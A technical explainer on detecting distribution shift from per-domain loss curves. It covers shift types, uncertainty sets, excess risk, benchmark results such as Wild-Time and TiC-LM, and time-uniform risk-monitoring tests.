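# Tracking losses across ordered domains to detect distribution shift, and what a sharp rise says about the source uncertainty set

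## Domains, losses and the question a rising loss poses

A supervised learning model predicts a label from an input, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray or a default from a loan application. Engineers fit the model to past cases whose labels they know, then apply it to new ones. Their estimates of its accuracy hold only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old. Often they do not, and statisticians call the difference distribution shift (or dataset shift). A common way to watch for it is to compute the model's average loss on successive batches of data, perhaps one per year, and look for a rise. A rise is easier to detect than to interpret, because quite different changes in the data can produce the same rise.

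### Domains, loss and risk

A domain is a body of data that comes from one distribution, such as one hospital's records, one year's photographs or the readings from one sensor setting. Some authors prefer the word "environment", which Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) use in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* for subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods. Source domains are the ones from which the engineers had labelled data when they trained the model. Target domains are the ones on which the model is used afterwards.

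Domains can be unordered, like five hospitals, or ordered, like five successive years. *Non-stationary Domain Generalization* (Pham, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) uses this distinction to separate two research problems. The older problem treats the domains as an unordered set, and the newer one treats them as a sequence in which each domain develops out of the one before. The paper's examples of such sequences are satellite images, which change as cities grow, clinical records, which change with the prevalence of disease, and portraits, which change with fashion.

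Order matters because neighbouring domains tend to resemble each other, so distance in time is a rough proxy for distance between distributions. For example, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's web text and tested it on text from other years. It compared each model's loss on a given year with the loss of a model trained on that year. The gap was smallest for adjacent years and widened with separation, and it was larger when a model was tested on text from after its training year than on text from before it.

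*A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes two research communities that use different terms for much the same thing. Researchers who study "domain shift" speak of a source and a target and usually receive the data in batches, while those who study "concept drift" speak of a previous state and a next state and receive the data as a stream. Labelled cases collected over several years fit either description.

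A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the true label. The simplest is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Log loss, which suits models that output probabilities, grows steeply as a model assigns less probability to what actually happened. The risk of a model is its expected loss on one domain. For a model $f$, a loss $\ell$ and a domain with distribution $P$,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

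where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the label. With the mistake-counting loss, risk is simply the error rate. The risk on source domain $k$ is $R_k$ and the risk on the target is $R_T$. Nobody observes these quantities directly; an average over a finite sample of labelled cases estimates them. Set the estimates out in the order of the domains and the result is a per-domain loss curve.

Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, produced curves of this kind for software that predicts whether a pupil will answer the next exercise correctly. Using data from five school years, 2019–2020 to 2023–2024, they trained each model on a sample from one year and scored it on that year and the later ones. Log loss rose with the age of the training data for every model they tried, by about 0.05 for a recurrent neural network and about 0.3 for the worst of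 the attention-based models. Since the pupils were the same for every model, the height of a loss curve depends on the model as well as the data.

### What can change in a distribution

A domain's distribution covers inputs and labels jointly, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

The three usual kinds of shift each change one factor and hold its partner fixed.

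- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs, $P(X)$, but not the relation of label to input, $P(Y\mid X)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
- **Label shift** changes how often each label occurs, $P(Y)$, but not what the cases with a given label look like, $P(X\mid Y)$. In flu season more patients have flu, though each of them coughs much as flu patients did in summer.
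- **Concept shift**, or concept drift in the narrow sense, changes $P(Y\mid X)$ itself. After a new clinical guideline, doctors may give a different diagnosis to a patient whose record looks exactly as it would have looked the year before.

Real changes rarely involve only one of these. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic alters the prevalence of a disease while mutations and partly effective vaccines alter its symptoms, which violates the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift. Xiong, Guo and Cai (2026), in *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer*, make a similar point about hospital records, where a new coding system or the COVID pandemic can change both the patients and the link between their records and their outcomes. Lee and colleagues frame their study of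 the school data around concept drift, but the share of correct answers also fell every year, from 72.8% to 66.0%, so label frequencies were changing too.

Knowing the kind of shift does not tell us whether it harms a classifier's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example of a label shift that barely affects a decent classifier. Two classes form round clouds of points in a plane, with centres four standard deviations apart. Class 1 makes up 70% of cases on the source and 30% on the target. A classifier that splits the plane halfway between the centres errs on about 2.3% of the cases in each class, so its risk is about 2.3% both before and after the shift.

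### The set a model's makers trained it to withstand

Ordinary training minimises average loss on the source data. A worst-case method instead minimises the highest risk over a collection of distributions, chosen by the user, that might plausibly turn up later. This collection is called the uncertainty set (or ambiguity set). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field that grew out of this idea and describes the set as a family of distributions consistent with what the user already knows. One natural choice contains every weighted mixture of the source domains, meaning every population that could be formed by taking some share of cases from each source year. Xiong and colleagues stress that a target may resemble no single source and still be close to such a mixture. Another choice contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the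 source distribution. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a short distance may leave the target outside the set, while a long one makes the model overly cautious. The worst-case guarantee applies only to targets whose distribution belongs to the set, which are called covered targets.

### Three questions that a rising loss runs together

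When a loss curve rises, people tend to treat three questions as one: whether the distribution has changed, whether the model has become worse, and whether the target has left the uncertainty set.

Detecting a change in the distribution means comparing two bodies of data, and does not require the model. To tell whether the model has become worse, we compare two risks. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful when the target risk $R_T$ exceeds the source risk $R_S$ by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, $R_T > R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, and benign otherwise. Whether the target has left the uncertainty set is also a question about distributions, because the definition of a covered target does not involve the loss. In practice, however, the loss is often the only evidence available.

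The first two questions can have different answers, because a detectable shift does not always lower accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) divided each of 14 datasets into familiar and shifted data and measured the accuracy of one pretrained classifier, TabPFN, on both parts. On hospital readmissions, with emergency admissions as the familiar data and elective ones as the shifted data, four standard shift detectors told the two apart perfectly, yet accuracy rose from 0.886 to 0.909. On census incomes, with men as the familiar data and women as the shifted data, it rose from 0.820 to 0.914. On forest-cover records, it fell from 0.904 at low elevations to 0.069 at high ones. Seven of the 14 shifts were harmful by the paper's threshold, a drop in accuracy of about 4.8 percentage points.

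These splits are artificial, but the COVID-19 pandemic produced a natural one. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that used both the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change, with some delay. The classifier's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, hardly changed. But that AUROC was an average over 14 conditions, and in the paper's simulated shifts the scores for single conditions changed more than the averages did, so the stable average may have hidden a decline on at least one condition.

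Hospitals sometimes have to act before they can answer either question. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off the alerts of a widely used sepsis model because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests a changed mix of patients as one possible cause. It also notes that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been warranted.

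A model's yearly accuracy can fall because the model has aged or because the cases have become harder for any model. In one experiment on American school portraits from 1930 to 2013, *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) attributes an apparent drop largely to harder data, since the model still reached 90% of its reference model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition of harmful shift covers both cases, because it concerns the effect on the user, whatever the cause.

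Suppose engineers train an X-ray classifier on equal numbers of cases from two hospitals, North and South, and define the uncertainty set as all mixtures of the two hospitals' cases. The classifier errs on 5% of North's cases and 20% of South's, so its error rate on the training mix is 12.5%. The engineers then deploy it at two new clinics.

The first clinic draws nine-tenths of its patients from the population that South serves and one-tenth from North's, and it takes its images the same way. The model's error rate there is $0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 18.5\%$. The distribution has changed and the model does worse than it did on the training mix, but the clinic is a mixture of North and South, so it lies inside the uncertainty set.

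The second clinic has a new scanner that produces sharp images unlike any from either hospital. These images happen to be easy to classify, and the classifier errs on 4% of them. The distribution has changed here too, but the model has not become worse. No mixture of North and South contains such images, so this clinic lies outside the set. Judging coverage by the rise in error alone would give the wrong answer for both clinics.

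### Seven years of one classifier

Suppose engineers trained a classifier on four source years and then froze it. They held out 2,000 labelled cases from each source year and obtained labels for 500 cases from each of the three years that followed.

| Year | Role | Labelled cases | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | source | 2,000 | 200 | 0.10 |
| 2 | source | 2,000 | 240 | 0.12 |
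| 3 | source | 2,000 | 220 | 0.11 |
| 4 | source | 2,000 | 280 | 0.14 |
| 5 | target | 500 | 75 | 0.15 |
| 6 | target | 500 | 80 | 0.16 |
| 7 | target | 500 | 130 | 0.26 |

Among the source years, year 4 was already noticeably harder for the classifier than year 1. Error rates in years 5 and 6 are slightly higher than in year 4, which could reflect a continuing slow decline in performance or nothing much. In year 7, however, the error rate is ten percentage points above that of year 6 and twelve above that of the worst source year.

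Suppose the engineers' uncertainty set consists of all weighted mixtures of years 1 to 4. Does the figure of 0.26 mean that year 7 lies outside this set, or could an unfavourable mixture of the old years or an unlucky sample of 500 cases have produced the same figure?

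## How a per-domain loss curve is measured and what can move it

The error rate of 0.26 in year 7 depends on choices the engineers made before counting any mistakes. They decided where one year's data ends and the next begins, stopped updating the classifier after year 4, and paid for 500 labels a year. Other choices could have produced a smoother or steeper curve for the same classifier on the same stream of cases.

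### Building the curve step by step

Engineers first split the stream into domains, usually by date. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of datasets that change over time, explicitly allows for two successive years sharing one distribution. Dates can also be wrong. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) took recent text from an August 2026 web crawl and kept only pages containing a June–August date. The paper warns that this filter does not guarantee a page's publication date and can let through older quotations and boilerplate. Old text in a new domain makes the domain look more familiar to an old model than it should.

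The next choice is whether to freeze the model or keep updating it. Let $L_{i,j}$ be the loss on domain $j$ of a model trained on data up to domain $i$. In a grid of these losses, each row shows one frozen model over time, like the classifier in the seven-year example. The diagonal shows a model retrained in every period, and its loss can stay flat through large changes because retraining adapts the model to them. Each column shows models of different ages on the same test data.

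Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a row with the diagonal. They trained a language model on news text from January 2012, then froze one copy and updated another every month. On later months, the frozen copy's perplexity was about 30% higher than the updated copy's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so the gap in log loss was about 0.26.

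Then the engineers score the model on labelled cases that played no part in training. Training loss will not do as the source baseline, because fitting adapts a model to the accidents of its training sample. For least-squares regression with $p$ coefficients, $n$ cases and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\tfrac{p}{n}\right)\ \text{on the training cases,}\qquad \sigma^2\left(1+\tfrac{p}{n}\right)\ \text{on fresh labels for the same inputs.}$$

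With 33 coefficients and 100 cases, the training loss is $0.67\sigma^2$ and the ordinary loss is $1.33\sigma^2$. Comparing the training loss of year 4 with the ordinary loss of year 5 would therefore show the error doubling even if the data had not changed.

Leaks can be subtler than this. Cases used to choose a model's settings are no longer properly held out, and Madaan and colleagues criticise earlier work on temporal shift for tuning on future data. Near-copies of training cases can also end up in the test data. The satellite images in *Wild-Time* come from a collection that keeps training and test locations apart, so a model cannot score well by remembering a particular building. In the same benchmark's hospital data, each admission is a separate record, so one patient can appear in both the training and test data.

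Finally, each point needs an interval. For an error rate $\hat r$ on $n$ independent cases, an approximate 95% interval is $\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$. In the seven-year example this gives 0.125 to 0.155 for year 4, 0.119 to 0.181 for year 5, 0.128 to 0.192 for year 6 and 0.222 to 0.298 for year 7. Years 5 and 6 are compatible with no change since year 4, but year 7 is not. Checking such intervals every year raises the chance of a false alarm, so alarm rules need more than this formula. If some patients had several records each, the true uncertainty would be larger. Published benchmarks often report a different kind of spread. The standard deviations in *Wild-Time*, for example, come from training each model three times, so they are little help in judging how much one frozen model's score depends on the sample of test cases.

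### How wide a domain should be

Loss estimates for narrow domains are noisy. Five hundred labels a year is about 42 a month, and at an error rate of 0.16 the monthly interval is plus or minus 0.11, so a jump of 0.10 could easily be missed.

A wide domain averages together losses from before and after a change, which can hide the change's timing and size. If the classifier's error rate were 0.16 until the end of June in year 7 and 0.36 from July onwards, the yearly figure would be 0.26, the same as if the rate had been 0.26 all year. Merging years 6 and 7 into one domain would lower the figure to 0.21. Collecting more labels is the only way to reduce the noise without widening the domains, and engineers cannot always choose the width. The hospital database in *Wild-Time* gives admission dates only as three-year ranges, to protect patients' privacy, which leaves two points on the curve after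 the training period.

Width may also matter when the domains serve as training groups. Yao and colleagues tested GroupDRO, which minimises the highest loss among groups, using overlapping windows of years as the groups. On school portraits, five-year windows gave 77.1% accuracy on later years, four-year windows 72.8% and two-year windows 73.4%. On satellite images, the shorter windows did slightly better. With only three training runs per setting, these results are weak evidence for any particular width.

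### One split or a stream

In a fixed-split evaluation, engineers train one model on all data before a chosen date and score it on every later period. In a streaming evaluation, they update the model at each date and score it on the next few periods. Yao and colleagues did both, looking ten years ahead for portraits and six for satellite images.

The fixed split shows how a single model ages over a long period, but the result depends on one starting date, which may be unusual. The stream averages over many starting dates and gives loss as a function of the model's age, which helps in deciding how often to retrain but is less useful for spotting an event. A change in 2016 affects the 2012 model at age four and the 2015 model at age one, so averaging by age makes a sharp rise in loss look gradual. To answer the question about year 7, the engineers need loss by calendar year.

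### Harder cases or a worse model

Neither design shows whether a loss rose because the model aged or because the cases got harder. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, has the same problem. It sets aside 254 puzzles posted in May and June 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of six of the nine language models it tests. A lower score on those puzzles could mean that the models had seen some of the older ones in training or that the new ones are harder, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

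Excess risk, also known as regret, is an attempt to separate them. It is the model's risk on a domain minus the lowest risk that any model of the same class $\mathcal F$ could reach there:

$$\mathcal{E}_P(f) = R_P(f) - R_P^*,\qquad R_P^*=\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}} R_P(g).$$

The change in risk between a source $S$ and a target $T$ then splits into two parts:

$$R_T(f)-R_S(f) = \underbrace{(R_T^*-R_S^*)}_{\text{change in difficulty}}+\underbrace{(\mathcal{E}_T(f)-\mathcal{E}_S(f))}_{\text{change in excess risk}}.$$

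Raw loss can rise by the same amount whether or not retraining would help. Suppose a model predicts $2x$ for a quantity that equals $2x$ plus noise of variance 1, where $x^2$ averages 1. Its mean squared error is 1. If a new instrument raises the noise variance to 2, the error doubles, but no model could do better, so the excess risk is still zero. If the noise variance stays at 1 and the true relation becomes $3x$, the model's predictions are off by a further $x$, which adds 1 to the error and also brings it to 2. The excess risk is then 1, and retraining would halve the error.

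In practice nobody knows the lowest reachable risk, so the engineers fit a fresh model to the new domain and use its error. That brings back the trouble with training loss, because the fresh model looks too good on the cases that shaped it. Xiong and colleagues correct for this in linear regression by dividing the fresh fit's squared errors by $n-p$ rather than $n$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(Y_i-\hat Y_i^{\text{old}})^2-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i}(Y_i-\hat Y_i^{\text{fresh}})^2.$$

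With 330 cases, 33 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the fresh fit's squared errors sum to about 297. Dividing by 330 gives a noise estimate of 0.9, so a perfect old model would seem to have an excess risk of 0.1. This spurious excess would double if the noise variance doubled, even though the measure is supposed to remove the effect of noise. Dividing by 297, the number of cases minus the number of coefficients, gives the correct value of 1.

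Raw loss still matters alongside excess risk, because every error affects users, whatever its cause. Difficulty here is also relative to a class of models. If linear models cannot express a relation, the resulting error counts as unavoidable for that class.

### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* was an early attempt to measure these curves across several fields. Its six tasks, drawn from five datasets, are to predict the sex of pupils from yearbook portraits, land use from satellite images, readmission within 15 days and death in hospital from medical codes, news category from headlines, and subject area from the titles of research papers. For the fixed split, Yao and colleagues held out 10% of each source period (20% for the hospital tasks) and compared performance on this held-out data with performance on the later periods. The figures below are for ordinary training and show per cent accuracy, except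 for hospital deaths, where they show AUROC.

| Task | Source years | Target years | Held-out source | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Hospital deaths | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
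| Paper titles | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but these gaps average about 11.5 points. They are also larger than a typical deployment should expect, because the researchers only admitted datasets on which performance fell substantially and chose each split date by trying a range of dates and keeping the one with the largest gap. The table is good evidence that such drops occur in real data, but it can't reliably show how common or how big they usually are.

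Performance does not always worsen as a model ages. It declined over time on the satellite and hospital tasks, and was best in the earliest target years on headlines and paper titles. But accuracy on portraits went up and down, and was higher in 1991–1996 than in 1981–1986.

To check whether the later cases were simply harder, Yao and colleagues trained models on data from all periods and tested them on the same later cases. Accuracy on headlines rose from 70.4% to 78.1%, and AUROC on hospital deaths from 72.9% to 91.0%, about the level on the source years. They concluded that difficulty did not cause the gaps. For readmission, however, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 57.2%, which does not support that conclusion. As the paper describes the procedure, the target set contains every later case, and the merged training data may include many of them. That would inflate these models' scores, because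 models tend to do better on cases they were trained on. Training loss cannot serve as a baseline for the same reason.

The benchmark results were discouraging for methods meant to withstand shift. GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training on five of the six tasks, all but predicting hospital deaths. In 2025, Madaan and colleagues used four of the same datasets to test a partly different set of methods, including averaging past models and extrapolating from them. No method consistently beat the most recent model.

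### Comparing an old model with a retrained one

*Tracking Adaptation Time* proposes metrics to distinguish failed adaptation from intrinsic difficulty, all based on $A(t,\tau)$, the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$.

- The **Temporal Transfer Ratio** is $A(t,\tau)/A(\tau,\tau)$, the old model's accuracy as a share of that of a reference model trained on the target period. The paper caps it at 1.
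- The **Temporal Adaptation Score** is the old model's average accuracy over the next $n$ periods, divided by the reference models' average over the same periods.
- The **Stability Horizon** is the largest number of periods ahead at which the ratio is still at least some threshold $\delta$.
- The **Drift Horizon** is the first period at which accumulated changes in accuracy, less a small allowance each time, exceed a threshold $\lambda$.

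Around 1970, the portrait model scored about 99% on its training period and about 77% on later ones, where it kept about 90% of its reference's accuracy. The reference models therefore scored roughly 86% on those later periods (77 / 0.9). Of the 22 points lost, about 13 are associated with harder data and 9 with the model's age. This split is reliable only if the reference is. A single year of yearbooks has a few hundred portraits, so a year can look hard because the reference model had little training data.

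On satellite images, a model that combined contrastive learning with streaming methods had the highest accuracy on its own period (32.8%) but an adaptation score of 63.4%. Synaptic Intelligence was less accurate on its own period (30.8%) but had a higher adaptation score (80.1%). Ranking the models by accuracy on their own period would not have shown this difference in adaptation.

The two horizons are less convincing. The Stability Horizon takes the last period above the threshold, so a model that fails for two years and then recovers is scored as if it had been stable throughout. The Drift Horizon uses raw accuracy with no reference model, so it does not correct for difficulty, and it counts improvements as drift. The paper interprets the Drift Horizons of about six years on satellite images as a common limit to adaptation. But it followed models for only six years and entered a 7 for any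 model that had not crossed the threshold, so most of the agreement between models may come from the length of the window.

All four metrics need labels from the later periods, and all but the Drift Horizon also need a model retrained on each of those periods. The paper computes them only after the whole sequence is complete.

### Rheumatoid arthritis, 2012 to 2020

Xiong and colleagues provide the most detailed recent curves based on excess risk. They predicted the disease activity of patients with rheumatoid arthritis in the next six-month window of their health records, as measured by a standard score based on 28 joints and a blood marker of inflammation. Each calendar year was a domain. For each target year, they trained on 100 labelled records from that year, with the preceding years as sources, and tested the model on the remaining records from that year and on later years up to 2020.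 Labels were scarce, with 5,093 for the whole period from 2009 to 2020.

Their own method, GUARD, refits a small linear layer that takes the deployed model's prediction as one of its inputs. The layer's coefficients are a weighted mixture of the target year's fit and the fits from earlier years. GUARD chooses the weights to keep the mixture close to the target year's fit while favouring years whose coefficients can be estimated precisely.

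| Method, fitted for 2012 | Excess risk in 2012 | Excess risk in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Target year only | 0.0699 | 0.5232 |
| All years pooled | 0.0216 | 0.1914 |
| Borrowing from similar years (TransGLM) | 0.0357 | 0.1678 |
| Mixture without the precision term | 0.0114 | 0.0341 |
| GUARD | 0.0134 | 0.0146 |

Every method was tested on the same patients in 2020, and the measure subtracts the error of a fresh fit, so noisier outcomes cannot explain the 7.5-fold rise in the first row. The poor start in that row probably has little to do with drift. The paper's prediction intervals are about 1.5 wide on the log scale, which implies a residual variance near 0.15. By a standard approximation, sampling error from estimating 33 coefficients with 100 labels would then add about 0.07 to the excess risk, almost exactly the reported figure. The excess risk rose further as the records moved away from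 those of 2012. With some 420 labels in an average year, leaving out the adjustment for residual variance would add about 0.01 to every entry, nearly as much as GUARD's whole excess risk.

GUARD's excess risk averaged 0.014 in the target year, across fits for the six target years from 2012 to 2017, and 0.016 six years later. The later average can include only three of those fits because the data end in 2020. After six years, the original pretrained predictor was better than GUARD at ranking patients with low disease activity above the rest, so the choice of measure affects which model seems to perform best over time.

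Hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes around 2016, in the middle of the follow-up. New drugs and treatment strategies also came into use over those years, and the study does not isolate the effect of any of these changes. GUARD's theory assumes that the distribution of inputs stays fixed and covers only changes in how outcomes depend on them, but a new coding system changes the inputs. Its flat curve is therefore an empirical result for these records that the theory does not guarantee.

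Excess risk may also have hidden a decline in the quality of the models' inputs. The old and fresh fits all used the same summary of each patient's history, which came from a neural network trained on records up to 2009. If that summary had become less informative, both errors in the formula would have risen together, so their difference would hardly have changed and only the raw loss would have shown the decline.

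### Language models by date of text

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built the largest grid of this kind, using 114 monthly releases of the web archive Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained language models month by month and tested them on held-out pages from every month, earlier and later. Because some months are harder than others, they subtracted the loss of a reference model of the same size trained on all months up to July 2024.

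A 3-billion-parameter model that trained only on new text each month had an average excess log loss of 0.027 on pages from the month it had just seen, 0.072 on earlier months and 0.161 on later ones. The last figure corresponds to a perplexity about 17% above the reference. Devoting half of each month's training to older pages cut the excess on earlier months to 0.024 but did not reduce it on later months, where it was 0.167.

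The reference is not a true minimum, because with twice as much training text, the model trained only on new pages beat it on current months, with an excess of −0.011. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each month but not between months, so a page that hardly changed could appear in an early month's training text and a later month's test text. This would make the models seem to become outdated more slowly than they do.

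If the months are comparable in difficulty, such a curve can also be used to estimate a model's effective cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) measures perplexity on monthly versions of a text dataset and takes the month with the lowest relative perplexity as the cutoff.

How quickly a model becomes outdated depends on the domain. In the *TiC-LM* runs without older pages, the excess on later months was 0.175 for the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, and 0.013 for answers on a mathematics forum. For the mathematics answers, the excess was higher on earlier months, at 0.048, because the older web pages contained more of the useful mathematics and the models lost some of it as they trained on newer text.

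## Testing whether the average loss has risen too far

In the seven-year example, the 95% interval for year 7's error rate lies wholly above the one for year 4. This is weaker grounds for an alarm than it appears, because an ordinary 95% interval accounts for only one check, and the engineers had also checked in years 5 and 6 and would have kept checking every year until they found a rise.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

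Suppose the distribution never changes and the engineers apply an ordinary 5% test to each new year's cases. The chance of a false alarm is 5% in any one year, but the chance of at least one in ten years is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

Pooling all the cases collected so far, instead of testing each year separately, lowers the 40% false-alarm rate but still leaves it too high. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts McPherson's calculation that testing a clinical trial's accumulating data ten times at the 5% level gives an overall false-positive rate of nearly 20%. The rate is lower than 40% because successive tests share much of their data. McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% per test brings the overall rate back to 5%, but only if exactly ten tests are planned. A deployed model has no planned last test,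 and with unlimited testing an ordinary test is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of up to 1,000 zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound on the mean with a 10% error rate. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they kept checking as the draws came in, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

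The simplest fix, a Bonferroni correction, divides the total error allowance among the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried checking every 25 draws and halving the allowance each time. The allowance then shrinks so fast that it cancels the benefit of the extra data, and the bound settles about 0.12 below the sample mean however long the sequence runs. With an allowance proportional to $1/i^2$ at check $i$, the bound does tighten, but it was still looser than a bound designed for continuous checking.

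### Bounds that hold at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size $t$, that with high probability all contain the true value:

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_t \in \mathrm{CI}_t\ \text{for all}\ t\ge 1)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Statisticians call such bounds time-uniform. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that a confidence sequence stays valid however often people look at the data, whereas an ordinary interval requires them to fix the sample size or stopping time before they see any.

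One way to construct such a bound is to imagine a gambler. Take losses $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1, and a candidate value $m$ for their mean. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the losses will average more than $m$, choosing each stake $\lambda_i \ge 0$ before seeing the next loss. After $t$ losses the gambler's wealth is

$$K_t(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i (Z_i-m)\bigr),$$

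with the stakes kept small enough that it never goes below zero. If the true mean is $m$ or less, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then states that the wealth has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. For $\delta = 0.025$ that level is 40. So a gambler who reaches 40 by betting against $m=0.12$ has either found good evidence that the mean is above 0.12 or been very lucky. The lower confidence bound is the smallest $m$ against which the gambler has not yet reached $1/\delta$. Frequent looks do no damage, because the inequality already covers every moment at once.

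This construction assumes that every loss has the same mean, which is false when the data drift. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, proved a bound for the average of means that may change at every step. For losses between 0 and 1, one 95% version of it is

$$\bar Z_t\ \pm\ \frac{1.7\sqrt{V_t\,(\log\log 2V_t+3.8)}+3.4\log\log 2V_t+13}{t}.$$

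Here $\bar Z_t$ is the average loss so far, and $V_t$ is the sum of the squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. The interval is therefore narrower when the losses vary little. This formula is convenient but rather loose. Howard and colleagues prefer bounds computed numerically, the best of which stay less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

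### The running-risk test

Podkopaev and Ramdas built their test from two such bounds. It concerns the running risk, the average of the risks on all target steps so far:

$$R_T^{(t)}(f)=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X_i'),Y_i')],$$

where each target case $(X_i',Y_i')$ may come from a different distribution. The null hypothesis is that no harmful shift ever occurs, meaning that the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance:

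$$H_0:\ R_T^{(t)}(f)\le R_S(f)+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}\quad\text{for all } t\ge1 .$$

The engineers choose the tolerance and a total false-alarm probability $\delta$, which they split into $\delta_S+\delta_T$. They then proceed as follows.

1. From held-out source cases, they compute an upper bound $\hat U_S$ on the source risk that is too low with probability at most $\delta_S$.
2. After each new labelled target case, or each batch, they compute a time-uniform lower bound $\hat L_t$ on the running risk. The probability that it is ever too high is at most $\delta_T$.
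3. They raise an alarm the first time that $\hat L_t > \hat U_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$.

An ordinary bound is enough for the source, because the engineers compute it only once. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta_S)/(2n_S)}$ to the average loss on $n_S$ source cases.

The proof of the false-alarm guarantee is short. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and both bounds hold. Then at every $t$,

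$$\hat L_t\ \le\ R_T^{(t)}(f)\ \le\ R_S(f)+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}\ \le\ \hat U_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

so the alarm never sounds. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the bounds to fail. The probability of that is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T=\delta$, however long the monitoring lasts.

The same argument works for a relative tolerance, such as a 10% increase over the source risk, or for a fixed ceiling, such as an error rate of 20%. The argument limits only false alarms, and how soon the test detects a real rise depends on the size of the rise, the number of labels and the tightness of the bounds.

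### What the guarantee assumes

The test requires a bounded loss, so it does not apply directly to the log-loss curves for pupils' answers or web text. Log loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives the true label approaches zero, and a few cases with very large losses could dominate the risk without appearing in the sample. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, is a bounded alternative.

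Podkopaev and Ramdas also assume that observations are independent, although the target distribution may change from one observation to the next. Hospital data with several records per patient would violate independence. The underlying theorem, from Howard and colleagues, does not need independence as long as each loss's mean is conditional on everything that came before it. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) drop the independence assumption and monitor the current risk instead of the running average.

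The test needs true labels for some target cases, though they may arrive late and in batches. The labelled cases must also be representative of the target. If doctors confirm only the diagnoses they find doubtful, the labelled cases will be harder than the rest and the estimated risk will be too high. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the test as its benchmark for monitoring with full labels and extends it to streams with few labels.

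### Simulated and real shifts

The paper's main simulation makes label shift harmful by moving the two classes closer together. Their centres are two standard deviations apart instead of four, and class 1 makes up 25% of source cases. The best classifier for this source misclassifies about 33% of class 1 and 6% of class 0, so its source risk is about 12.7%. Its risk rises with the share of class 1, and the increase over the source risk passes a tolerance of five percentage points when that share reaches about 44%.

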